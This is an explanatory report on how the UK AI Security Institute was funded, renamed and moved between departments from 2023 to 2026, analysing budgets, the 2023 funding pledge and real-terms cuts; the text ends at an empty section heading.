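# Funding, computing power and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

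## What the institute is and how public money reaches it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Its mission, according to its official page, is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its staff test leading models before and after release, report their findings to ministers and allied governments, and research ways to make such systems safer. AISI is not a regulator and cannot block a release. It sees unreleased models because their developers have agreed to let it. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. DSIT (2026) stated in its annual report and accounts for 2025/26 that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models.

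The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs skilled researchers and computing power, both of which are expensive. Researchers who can do the work could also take jobs at the companies whose models they test, and testing a large model takes a great deal of processor time. AISI also pays contractors for specialist work and gives grants to outside researchers. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, priority access to publicly funded supercomputers and over £15 million in grants.

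### Names and parent bodies

The organisation went through four names in under two years, then changed departments.

| From | Name | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | DSIT |
| Later in 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | DSIT |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | DSIT |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |

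The government initially promised the Taskforce £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned it into a standing institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Peter Kyle, a Labour technology secretary, later chose the word "Security" for its name to reflect threats such as AI-assisted weapons and cyber-attacks. In a written statement, he argued that the government's plans for growth through AI depended on mitigating the risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

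In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT and divided its functions among other departments. Official sources differ on where AISI went. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported Baroness Smith's written statement to Parliament of 21 July, which said that responsibility for AISI was moving to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government, with changes taking effect that day where possible. Computer Weekly quoted the same passage, and the government repeated it the next day in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Two days later, a press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, placed AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which Burnham had just created. Computer Weekly reported that a minister, Ruth Anderson, also gave the OPMC as the destination.

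The two versions are consistent. According to the fact sheet, the OPMC houses No. 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and cabinet, so a team can belong to the Cabinet Office as its department and to the OPMC within it. The Cabinet Office is the better parent to use when tracing AISI's funding, because it is the one named in the formal statement to Parliament and on AISI's current GOV.UK page, and the fact sheet mentions no separate budget for the OPMC.

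### From the Treasury to the institute

Public money for AISI starts with a spending review, in which the Treasury agrees spending limits with each department for several years ahead. The June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028/29 and capital budgets up to 2029/30, according to DSIT's Main Estimate memorandum for 2026/27 (DSIT, 2026). DSIT's share included £240 million for AISI, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. At this stage the department has a spending limit and plans for the money, but has not received any cash.

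The department then divides its total among programmes, a process civil servants call business planning. The resulting allocations are sums planned for particular purposes. In October 2025, DSIT published its research and development allocations to 2029/30, including a yearly figure for AISI (DSIT, 2025).

A department needs Parliament's approval before it can spend the money it has planned for. Parliament votes each year on documents called Estimates. The Main Estimate comes near the start of the financial year (DSIT's memorandum for 2026/27 appeared on 27 May 2026), and the Supplementary Estimate revises it near the end. MPs approve a few very large totals and do not vote on AISI separately. In the Supplementary Estimate for 2025/26, DSIT asked for a capital total of £14,486.3 million, and AISI's planned research spending was less than 0.5% of that. The headings below the totals are also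 broad. DSIT puts "AI" under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", together with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. AISI presumably falls there too.

Once Parliament has voted the money, authority to spend it passes down a chain of named officials, which DSIT (2026) described in its accounting officer system statement. The Treasury limits how much the department may commit without asking. Within those limits, the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, answers personally to Parliament for the money. The permanent secretary delegates budgets to directors general, who pass authority on to directors and their deputies. Civil Service World called AISI a DSIT directorate, which would put its budget at director level. New projects worth more than £40 million also had to go to the department's investment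 committee.

An allocation can still change after this. DSIT warned in the Main Estimate memorandum that ministers might redeploy underspends during the year, and in its research plans it reserved the right to move funds between years and to cut work that was not delivering. Some budgets are ring-fenced, which means a department cannot spend them on other purposes without the Treasury's express permission. DSIT's published list of ring-fenced items for 2026/27 includes depreciation and a group of loans and investments, but not AISI. Going by that list, the department could have cut AISI's budget to relieve pressure elsewhere without asking the Treasury.

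AISI then spends the money on salaries, invoices and grants. The department reports the total spent in the year, called the outturn, against the Estimate in its annual accounts. DSIT's outturn for 2025/26 was £15,506.1 million, £862.5 million below the Estimate. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) gives a shortfall of £735.5 million for the year before. Budgets are more dependable than these sums suggest, because about three-quarters of the 2025/26 gap arose in items that are hard to forecast, such as currency movements and pension valuations. The department's planned capital spending came within one per cent of its budget. These figures don't show whether AISI itself spent more or less than its allocation.

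AISI's move to the Cabinet Office complicates the 2026/27 figures because DSIT drew up the Main Estimate, with AISI's money in it, two months before Burnham abolished the department. When responsibility for government cyber security moved the other way, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, on 3 June 2025, the budget followed only at the Supplementary Estimate, which DSIT (2026) explained in a memorandum published the following February. DSIT also restated earlier years' figures as if the cyber teams had always belonged to it. If the Treasury handles AISI in the same way, the transfer will appear in early 2027, and older figures for both departments may change.

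### Day-to-day, capital and research money

British government departments have two main kinds of budget. The resource budget pays for running costs within the year, such as ordinary staff and offices. The capital budget pays for things whose value lasts beyond the year. A spending review sets limits on both, called departmental expenditure limits. A separate category, annually managed expenditure, covers less predictable spending and has little bearing on AISI.

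DSIT's capital budget covers research and development as well as buildings and machines, and most of it goes to research and development. DSIT lists AISI in its table of research spending, beside the Met Office and the UK Space Agency, at £69.0 million for 2025/26. The table follows the Frascati definition, the international standard for what counts as research and development. Because DSIT treats research as capital, AISI's £69.0 million should be capital too.

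That last step is an inference, though the dates support it. DSIT plans to give AISI money in 2029/30, a year for which the spending review set capital budgets but no resource budgets. Funding from the resource budget could not yet have a settled figure for that year.

A research organisation's wages can also count as capital. When the UK Space Agency joined DSIT in April 2026, the department had to move the pay of the agency's corporate staff from the capital budget to administration. So AISI's capital allocation is not necessarily for computers, and it could include the pay of the institute's researchers. AISI also employs policy, operations and strategy staff, and it has used office space and corporate services that a department may charge elsewhere. The institute's full cost could therefore be higher than the figure in the research table.

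### Why AISI has no accounts of its own

Whether a public body publishes accounts depends largely on its legal and administrative form. DSIT's 2026 system statement lists the bodies separate from the core department, including the Met Office, UK Research and Innovation (the main public funder of research) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. Such bodies have an accounting officer who answers to Parliament for their funds, and many have an independent board. AISI is not on the list because it was part of the core department, like any other directorate, and the department's accounts included its spending alongside that of the rest of the department.

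DSIT's annual report gives total spending for ARIA but not for AISI. ARIA's final capital budget for 2025/26 was £183.7 million and its total spending was £152 million, so it spent well below its budget. DSIT allocated AISI £66 million at the start of 2025/26 and raised the figure to £69.0 million in February 2026, but the spending tables in the department's financial review have no line for the institute. AISI appears in the text of the annual report, in passages on achievements and future funding. Its move to the Cabinet Office does not by itself change this, because AISI is still a unit inside a department.

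Its finances therefore have to come from several kinds of document, which deserve different degrees of trust.

Announcements are the weakest guide to what happens in a given year. They are good evidence of a ministerial promise, but often of little else. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists "an additional £120 million" for AISI without saying which years it covers, although another item in the same package has a figure per year. The money would transform the institute's budget if spread over two years, but would be a modest supplement over ten.

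Departmental plans are a better source because they divide the money by year and their totals have to add up. DSIT still told readers to treat its research plans as a guide that might not match actual spending. It similarly warned that the research tables in its Estimates memoranda, which it supplies at the request of a committee of MPs, do not represent "a firm spending commitment".

The notes to such tables can also be wrong. In its memorandum of February 2026, DSIT attributed the lack of any AISI research spending in 2024/25 to the institute having been "established at the start of 2025-26". But the institute had existed under one name or another since 2023 and was already testing models in 2024/25, and DSIT itself had described the £66 million for 2025/26 as "continued investment". AISI probably got its own line in the table in 2025/26, and its earlier spending is probably included in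 another line.

AISI's website is out of date. Its "About" page still names DSIT as the parent and lists funding of £66 million "per financial year". That figure was only the opening allocation for 2025/26, and the plans for later years are lower.

Ministers' answers to parliamentary questions can fill some of the gaps, since an MP or peer may ask for a figure that no table contains, including past spending. Ministers are expected to correct wrong answers, which gives these figures more weight than those in a press release. But no auditor checks them before publication, and a minister need only answer the question as put. A reply about "funding" may refer to the amount allocated, the amount actually spent (the outturn) or a total over several years, so the number has to be read together with the wording of the question.

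The department's accounts are the most reliable source because they are audited and record money already spent. They show how much the whole department spent and broadly where, but they don't list AISI's spending separately. For AISI, they are mainly useful for checking that other figures fit within the larger total.

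## The £100 million start-up allocation of 2023

### What the government announced in April

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on very large collections of text, images or other data so that a single system can do many different jobs. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, called the money "initial start-up funding" and gave no period for spending it.

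The Taskforce's first aim was to build "sovereign" capability in foundation models, which usually means capability under national control. The release did not define the term but linked it to public services that could use such models. The second aim was to spread the use of safe and reliable models across the economy. The Taskforce would spend the money on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and ministers expected the first public service pilots within six months, by late October 2023. They suggested the technology could speed up medical diagnosis and change teachers' daily work.

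Safety was already in the announcement, mostly as a condition for adoption, since businesses and the public would use these models only if they trusted them. Donelan went a little further and described safety and reliability as the greatest capability the country could develop. But the announcement contained nothing about testing companies' models for dangerous abilities, which is now AISI's main work.

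Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's vaccine supplies in 2020. They mainly copied its speed and its direct line to the prime minister, and little of its financial arrangements. In its first progress report, the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The £100 million was therefore an ordinary departmental budget from the start.

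The £100 million was also separate from the roughly £900 million for computing in the March 2023 Budget, which was for an "exascale" supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers. The April release described the £100 million as additional to that money. The two are easy to confuse because the Taskforce was supposed to help ensure that the government invested the computing money well. This gave it some influence over the £900 million, but the money was not in its budget, and adding the two sums would overstate its funding about tenfold.

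### From building models to testing them

The original purpose lasted about two months. On 24 May, *Artificial Intelligence* (Scully, 2023), a minister's written answer to an MP, still described the £100 million as money for "accelerating the UK's capability". On 7 June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. On 18 June, the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, to chair the Taskforce.

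The UK government announced Hogarth's appointment in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, which made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the summit. The government still promised to seize the opportunities of AI, but said much less about public services than it had in the April release. It also reported that AI companies had agreed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. This access made a testing programme practical, since outsiders can learn only a limited amount about an unreleased model.

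Hogarth made the change explicit on 7 September, when he opened the first progress report by describing the Taskforce's mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". His examples were models that could help with cyber-attacks or make biological threats worse. In April "safe" had mostly meant dependable enough to use, but it now also meant unlikely to help someone cause a catastrophe. The Taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce the same day, and its new advisory board included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Another member, the general practitioner Helen Stokes-Lampard, was there to speak for the uses of AI in front-line services. The report announced partnerships with organisations that test models or study their risks, but no public service pilots.

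Ministers were slower to change how they described the money. In a statement to UK Parliament later that month, they said the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk, but they still described the £100 million as funding to help the country adopt safe AI. A minister later described the same £100 million as keeping Britain "at the forefront of AI safety research", in an answer that appears in *Artificial Intelligence* on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

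Hogarth (2023) published a second progress report on 30 October, around the time the first pilots were due. Its published summary covers recruitment, 11 partner organisations, help with setting up a supercomputer in Bristol, and research for the summit, but again does not mention pilots. The AI Safety Institute announced in the third report, after almost eight months of operation, that it had begun testing advanced models before their release.

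In November 2023 the government formally split the Taskforce's original mission. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that founded the institute, gave it safety research and testing. Two other "core parts" of the mission stayed in DSIT as policy functions: finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities. The paper counted the whole £100 million as funding for AI safety and set none of it aside for these two functions.

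The government kept both aims. Later that month Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government saw advantages in a sovereign language model but would wait for evidence before deciding whether to acquire one (transcript in *Large language models*, 2023). Meanwhile, individual departments were working out their own uses for AI. By 2024/25 the Government Digital Service, another part of DSIT, was doing much of the public sector work. DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2024–25* (2025) describes trials of AI tools for civil servants and a £42 million fund for three projects in areas such as call centres and casework. This was close to what the Taskforce had originally set out to do, but it was done by other teams with separate funding.

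The ministers' change of course was disputed at the time. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) concluded that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and that leadership in safety would depend on a strong commercial and academic sector. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who gave evidence, complained of a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, replied that the work was still balanced and that only the public rhetoric had changed. Hogarth defended the order of priorities, saying that the national security problems were urgent and the opportunities could come afterwards.

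McLean had a point about the government as a whole, which was still paying for other programmes to encourage the use of AI. But the change at the Taskforce went well beyond rhetoric, because its money was for infrastructure and procurement in April and was paying for a research institute by November. Camrose conceded to the committee that the emphasis had shifted towards safety after the government's AI white paper of March 2023.

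### What the Taskforce and the institute spent

Camrose made the period for the £100 million public in his evidence and in a letter he sent to the Lords committee on 8 December 2023. According to the committee's report, which cites the letter, the money covered two financial years, 2023/24 and 2024/25, with a budget of £35.5 million for the first. That leaves £64.5 million for the second.

About 86.6 per cent of the first year's budget (roughly £30.7 million) was capital and 13.4 per cent (roughly £4.8 million) was resource. The committee noted that the resource part typically includes salaries, which could suggest that nearly all the money was for equipment. But ten days before his letter, Camrose had told the peers that the institute's budget went "principally on people", meaning both its own staff and outside experts, and also on computing and a highly secure workplace.

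The two accounts are compatible if DSIT counted most of the researchers' pay and outside contracts as capital spending. DSIT later treated AISI as research spending, which suggests that it did. Alternatively, Camrose may have been speaking loosely or referring to later years. Either way, the large capital share is weak evidence that the Taskforce spent £30 million on computers.

These figures are all budgets, not what the Taskforce and AISI actually spent. In November 2023, when the financial year was almost two-thirds over, Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, asked Camrose how much had been spent. He gave the annual budget and offered a more detailed breakdown in writing. The figures that the committee took from his letter were also budgets.

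No figure for actual spending in either year has been found. The Taskforce had promised that its spending would go through DSIT's annual accounts in the usual way, but the 2024/25 expenditure summary groups the core department's spending under the broad headings of the Estimate. DSIT's later research table has no figure for AISI in that year either.

| Financial year | Budget | Basis for the figure | Outturn |
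|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | £35.5 million | Camrose's letter to the Lords committee | None found |
| 2024/25 | £64.5 million | The £100 million less the first year's budget | None found |

The Taskforce may not have spent its full £35.5 million in the first year. It started with almost no technical staff and was still recruiting in the autumn, and new units that budget for a full team but hire gradually usually underspend. However, it could pay outside organisations much sooner than it could hire, and it had 11 partners by the end of October. If money was left over in March 2024, DSIT might have carried it into 2024/25 or used it elsewhere. The £64.5 million is therefore only the budget as of December 2023, and it may have changed afterwards, particularly since a new government took office partway through 2024/25.

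The Bletchley Park summit almost certainly had its own funding, separate from the Taskforce's, at least in large part. DSIT's *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024), a response to a freedom of information request, puts the summit's cost to the department at £27.7 million in 2023/24 but does not identify the budget that paid for it. That is more than three-quarters of the Taskforce's money for the year. Hosting a two-day conference is also mostly a running cost, and the Taskforce had only about £4.8 million for running costs.

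In its April 2024 reply to the Lords committee, the UK government listed £100 million for the AI Safety Institute among the sums it had "invested" over the previous decade. But the 2024/25 financial year had only just begun, and most of the £64.5 million for that year must still have been unspent, so "invested" can only have meant "committed".

### The pledge to the end of the decade

The November 2023 paper also promised that, after the £100 million ran out, the institute would receive an annual amount equal to the Taskforce's 2024/25 funding for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds".

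The paper did not state this annual amount. Based on the December budgets, it was £64.5 million. Camrose had told the committee on 28 November that it was "about £65 million a year", or £400 million in total. Harding had suggested £100 million a year in her question, apparently mistaking the start-up allocation for an annual budget.

The total depends on which years count. The paper gave no end year for the decade, and Camrose did not say whether his £400 million included 2023/24.

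| Years of level funding at £64.5 million | Total | Total with 2023/24 added |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 to 2028/29 | £322.5 million | £358.0 million |
| 2024/25 to 2029/30 | £387.0 million | £422.5 million |

The £400 million best fits funding up to March 2030. Six years at Camrose's rounded £65 million come to £390 million, which a minister speaking from memory could easily call £400 million. The Lords committee described the £400 million as including the first £100 million, which would leave £300 million for the five years from 2025/26, or £60 million a year. That is a little below the level promised in the paper, but the difference may just be rounding, since the total was only ever given as "circa £400 million". The annual figure is therefore safer to use.

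The condition gave later governments wide discretion. It required the institute to prove its case without specifying what evidence would be enough, who would judge it or when. Camrose paraphrased it as a need to "demonstrate ongoing value added", which is an easier test, because an institute could do valuable work every year and still fail to persuade the Treasury that it needed £64.5 million to do it. The wording also did not provide for the annual amount to rise with inflation.

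The pledge also came with no new source of money. The paper said the funding would come out of the government's overall research and development budget, which was due to reach £20 billion the following year, so AISI would have to compete with other research for its share. In November 2023 ministers could only state an intention for the later years, because they had no agreed departmental budget to pay for it. DSIT did not secure its settlement for 2025/26 until the Autumn Budget of 2024, when Labour was in government.

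People soon began to repeat the total without the condition. In a May 2024 letter to Donelan, the chair of the Lords committee, Baroness Stowell (2024), wrote that the government "has allocated circa £400 million" to the institute. She was contrasting this allocation with the government's slow progress on copyright. But about three-quarters of the £400 million was for years in which the institute still had to show that it needed the money. In its reply to the committee a few weeks earlier, the government had counted only the £100 million.

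The £66 million for 2025/26 on the AISI website is slightly above the promised level in cash terms, but later plans are lower.

### The figure of £50 million a year

Accounts of AISI's early funding often give its budget as £50 million a year, but no official source for this figure has been found. The April 2023 announcement gave a lump sum without the period it covered, the November paper gave no annual amount in pounds, and Camrose's figure was £65 million.

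The £50 million figure most likely comes from dividing the £100 million by the two financial years it covered. The first year's budget was £14.5 million below that average and the second year's was £14.5 million above it. Ministers had promised to continue the second-year budget of £64.5 million, so the £66 million for 2025/26 was an increase of about 2 per cent. Comparing it with the £50 million average would wrongly suggest an increase of about a third.

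## Annual budgets and the 2025 spending review

In its research plans of 30 October 2025, DSIT allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In later documents, DSIT changed only the 2025/26 figure.

| Financial year | Plan of October 2025 | Later change | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | Up to £69.0 million in February 2026 | None found |
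| 2026/27 | £60 million | None in the Main Estimate of May 2026 | Year in progress |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | None | |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | None | |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | None | |
| Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | | |

The Autumn Budget of 2024 funded the first year, and the spending review of June 2025 provided the £240 million. DSIT had not finished dividing its research money among programmes when it presented its Main Estimate for 2025/26, so AISI's allocation was not settled until after the year had begun. The table leaves out the extra £120 million of October 2026 because HM Treasury did not say which years it covers.

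### The £240 million headline

HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) allocates AISI £240 million "to remain at the forefront of frontier AI research". This is one of four items in the department's settlement to be funded from "over £2 billion" for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The review does not split the £240 million by year or give AISI's existing funding, and both figures are needed to tell whether the sum was a rise or a cut.

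It was also unclear how many years the money covered. The Treasury promised the £2 billion "over the SR period", but the review set day-to-day budgets for three new years and capital budgets for four. In the department's budget table, on the page before AISI's line, the "SR 2025 Period" starts in 2023/24 because the Treasury used that year as the baseline for measuring growth. By contrast, the Treasury explicitly dated the department's main research programmes from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Civil Service World reported AISI's £240 million in an article that opened with a different sum for DSIT, which it said would last "the next three years".

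AISI's £240 million covers four years, as DSIT's yearly figures showed in October. That averages £60 million a year, a cut of 9 per cent from £66 million. Over three years, it would have averaged £80 million a year, a rise of 21 per cent.

The £240 million settlement was AISI's entire research allocation for four years, an average of £60 million a year. Continuing at the previous £66 million a year would have cost £264 million over the same period, or £24 million more.

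Most of the sums in the document are multi-year totals, so the Treasury was not singling AISI out. Such totals do little harm for a new programme, which has no earlier budget to compare them with. But AISI already had an annual budget, and giving its funding as a multi-year total made a cut look like an investment.

### What the plan commits the government to

In October DSIT described the purpose of the money more modestly than the Treasury had. Its footnote to AISI's line says the funding "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations over the SR period", which means DSIT was not planning for the institute to grow.

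The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the figures. If AISI's operations cost £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million would not maintain them without savings. One-off costs in 2025/26, such as equipment, could explain the difference, as could AISI spending less than its full allocation when DSIT drew up the plan, but DSIT gave no such reason. DSIT had to account for the drop in its Main Estimate memorandum of May 2026, because MPs expect a note on any large change. It put the fall at £9.0 million, or 13.0 per cent, from the final 2025/26 budget of £69.0 million. It said only that the decrease was "in line with the Spending Review settlement", and did not explain why the settlement reduced the budget.

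DSIT acknowledged in a footnote that it copied the £60 million in the May memorandum from its October plans, so the memorandum does not independently confirm the figure either.

DSIT probably reached AISI's yearly figures by dividing £240 million by four, since each year's allocation is £60 million. A budget built up from planned work would normally vary a little. The Met Office's allocation, for example, jumps in 2027/28, when a payment for its supercomputer is due. AISI's flat allocation suggests that nobody had yet costed its work as far ahead as 2029/30.

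The yearly figures are also only a guide, since DSIT reserved the right to move research money between years and programmes. For example, it might move a project's money to another year if the project is unavoidably delayed, or move money from a grant scheme with few applicants to another programme. Moving money into a later year needs the Treasury's cooperation, through a procedure called Budget Exchange in which a department gives up part of this year's budget and the Treasury adds the same amount to a later year's. DSIT used it to move £34.3 million for rural mobile coverage from 2025/26 into 2026/27. If AISI were slow to hire or sign contracts, DSIT could in principle carry the unspent money into a later year in the same way, or it could spend the money on something else.

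This flexibility can also work in AISI's favour, and may have done so in 2025/26. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum sent to MPs in February 2026, records an increase of £3.0 million, or 4.5 per cent, in the institute's budget for the year. DSIT explained only changes of more than 10 per cent, so the source of the money is unclear. In the same table, it attributed an increase for its smaller research programmes to "headroom identified in the year", meaning spare money elsewhere in the department. AISI's increase may have come from there too. If so, it was a one-off, which is consistent with the budget's return to £60 million in April 2026.

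DSIT promised to look for opportunities to raise ARIA's allocation every year, but made no such promise to AISI.

The figures for the last two years are the least certain. The Treasury's 2025 document also refers to a "Spending Review 2027", so ministers expected to review departmental budgets again before 2028/29 began, and could raise or lower AISI's allocation then.

### What is known about actual spending

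No figure for AISI's actual spending in 2025/26 has come to light. The best available guide is its final budget of £69.0 million, which was set only weeks before the financial year ended, although AISI could have spent less.

AISI's outturn for 2025/26 may still be published. In its February 2026 memorandum, DSIT listed each research body's budget beside its final outturn for the previous year. A similar table in early 2027 would include AISI's figure. But DSIT supplied the table at MPs' request, and the Cabinet Office may not do the same.

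In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen AISI's "capacity, resources and global partnerships". Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, described the partnerships at some length but gave no figure for AISI's resources.

In June 2026, the third month of the 2026/27 financial year, the AI Security Institute still advertised funding of £66 million a year on its website, 10 per cent more than its planned budget. In the same line it cited "long-term resourcing commitments", which did exist but were for the lower amount.

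### The cut after inflation

The budget falls from £66 million to £60 million in the first year, a cut of 9.1 per cent in cash terms. The cash budget then stays flat, so rising prices reduce what it can buy.

The simplest assumption is that prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the Bank of England's inflation target. Prices in 2029/30 would then be 1.0824 times their 2025/26 level (1.02⁴). Dividing £60 million by 1.0824 gives £55.4 million in 2025/26 prices, which is £10.6 million, or 16 per cent, less than £66 million. The cash cut accounts for £6 million of the difference and inflation for the other £4.6 million.

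| Financial year | Budget in cash | Prices (2025/26 = 1) | Budget in 2025/26 prices | Compared with £66 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £60 million | 1.0200 | £58.8 million | −10.9% |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | 1.0404 | £57.7 million | −12.6% |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | 1.0612 | £56.5 million | −14.3% |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | 1.0824 | £55.4 million | −16.0% |

The £240 million over four years is worth about £228 million in 2025/26 prices. Keeping the 2025/26 level in real terms would have taken £264 million in those prices, so the plan is about 13 per cent short.

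In spring 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, forecast that consumer prices would rise by 2.3 per cent in 2026 and by 2 per cent a year after that (*Where can I find your latest forecasts*). At those rates the 2029/30 budget is worth £55.3 million, almost the same as before. The Treasury usually adjusts public spending with the GDP deflator, which covers prices across the whole economy. The OBR's spring forecasts for economic growth imply that the deflator will rise by just under 2 per cent a year, which gives £55.5 million, so the choice of index makes little difference.

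The spring forecast is now out of date. Energy prices rose sharply during 2026 and pushed up inflation, according to *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Office for Budget Responsibility, 2026), which accompanied the OBR's new forecast on 28 October. *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* (Saker-Clark, 2026) reported that the OBR expected households to face significantly higher inflation than it had previously forecast. The spring figures therefore almost certainly understate the cut.

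Two sets of independent forecasts illustrate the difference. In October 2026, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a public finance research institute, forecast consumer price inflation of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3 per cent in 2027, before a return to 2 per cent in 2028, as reported in Xinhua's *Britain's economy faces multiple headwinds* (2026). The average of independent forecasts that HM Treasury (2026) compiled in May has a higher peak in 2026 and a faster fall.

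| Forecast | Inflation in 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2029 | £60 million in 2029/30, in 2025/26 prices | Compared with £66 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 2.0%, 2.0%, 2.0%, 2.0% | £55.4 million | −16.0% |
| OBR, spring 2026 (since revised upwards) | 2.3%, 2.0%, 2.0%, 2.0% | £55.3 million | −16.3% |
| Average of independent forecasts, May 2026 | 3.6%, 2.7%, 1.8%, 2.0% | £54.3 million | −17.7% |
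| IFS, October 2026 (2029 assumed) | 3.1%, 3.0%, 2.0%, 2.0% | £54.3 million | −17.7% |

The two independent forecasts differ, but both imply a real cut of nearly 18 per cent. Neither is official, so this figure is an estimate of the effect of higher inflation, not a calculation from the OBR's October figures. All the forecasts are for calendar years, while AISI's budget runs from April to March, but adjusting for this changes the results by only about £0.2 million.

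The size of the real-terms cut depends more on the starting budget than on the inflation forecast. Measured from the final 2025/26 budget of £69.0 million, the cut by 2029/30 is about 20 per cent with inflation at 2 per cent, and 21 per cent on the independent forecasts. The £66 million figure is the fairer baseline if the extra £3.0 million was a one-off. If AISI used the extra money for lasting commitments, such as new staff, the larger cut measured from £69.0 million is closer to what it would have to absorb.

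AISI would need £71.4 million in 2029/30 to match the buying power of its £66 million in 2025/26 if inflation is 2 per cent a year, or about £73 million on the independent forecasts. Both figures assume that its costs rise in line with general prices. AISI spends most of its money on specialist researchers and computing, and the cost of either could move quite differently.

### Whether the government kept the 2023 pledge

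The 2023 pledge would have given AISI about £64.5 million a year for the rest of the decade. The Labour government met that level in 2025/26, when the opening allocation was £1.5 million higher. Plans for the following years give AISI £60 million a year, which is £4.5 million, or 7 per cent, less than the pledge. Over four years, the shortfall comes to £18 million. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, because the pledge was to repeat a cash amount.

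The government had changed since the pledge was made, and new ministers are not bound by their predecessors' spending plans. This is more relevant than the condition the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had attached to the pledge, which was that AISI still needed the money. A minister could cite that condition to argue that AISI had shown it needed only £60 million and that the pledge was never broken. This argument is weak without some sign that anyone assessed AISI's needs and found them to be lower, and neither the Treasury, in AISI's line of the settlement, nor DSIT, in its footnote, referred to the condition.

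Funding comes closer to the pledge when measured as a total. The original £100 million, the £66 million for 2025/26 and the £240 million add up to £406 million, close to Camrose's £400 million as the Lords committee understood it. This could be a coincidence, and the yearly comparison should count for more because the pledge was for an annual amount. Still, a minister could accurately say that the government had honoured the £400 million.

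The yearly comparison is uncertain, partly because DSIT may have cut the 2024/25 budget from £64.5 million to £60 million after December 2023. If it did, the current plans match the pledge exactly.

The two figures may also not cover the same things. The 2023 budgets included some money for running costs, but the £60 million comes from a table of research spending. If AISI had a separate running-cost budget of at least £4.5 million a year, its total funding would reach the promised level, but there is little sign of such a budget. The Treasury described its £240 million as funding for the institute, without limiting it to research, and DSIT's research table shows exactly the same total. Any additional money is more likely to cover shared overheads, such as office space, than AISI's own work.

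On the available evidence, the government kept its pledge for one year and planned to fund AISI below the promised level for the next four. The October 2026 money could close the gap. If AISI receives at least £18 million of the additional £120 million before April 2030, its total funding for those four years will reach the level promised in 2023.

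## How the budget has held up against pressure on public spending

AISI's planned budget fell once between July 2024 and October 2026, by £6 million a year in the 2025 spending review, and in October 2026 the Treasury promised it another £120 million. Over that period it went through a change of government, a squeeze on departments' running costs, the abolition of its parent department and a Budget drawn up under rising borrowing costs, any of which could have cost it much of its funding.

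### The change of government in 2024

Labour took office in July 2024 and audited the spending plans it had inherited. Ministers then cancelled computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, so Labour might not fund other Conservative promises on AI. AISI's funding after March 2025 depended on such a promise, and the condition attached to it made the promise easy for Labour to drop.

Labour kept the institute and maintained its level of funding for a year. That autumn Peter Kyle told a committee of MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the chancellor had faced "difficult decisions" but had still raised public research spending to more than £20 billion. He said this increased DSIT's research budget by 8.5 per cent in real terms. AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 came from that settlement.

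AISI's budget rose by about 2 per cent in cash, which was less than inflation and much less than DSIT's 8.5 per cent. A matching rise would have taken it to £70 million before adjusting for inflation. But most of DSIT's new money was for subscriptions to European research programmes, which it expected to cost £1.4 billion more in 2025/26, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025). AISI did well compared with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), whose allocation fell by £1.1 billion according to the same report.

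### The 2025 squeeze on running costs

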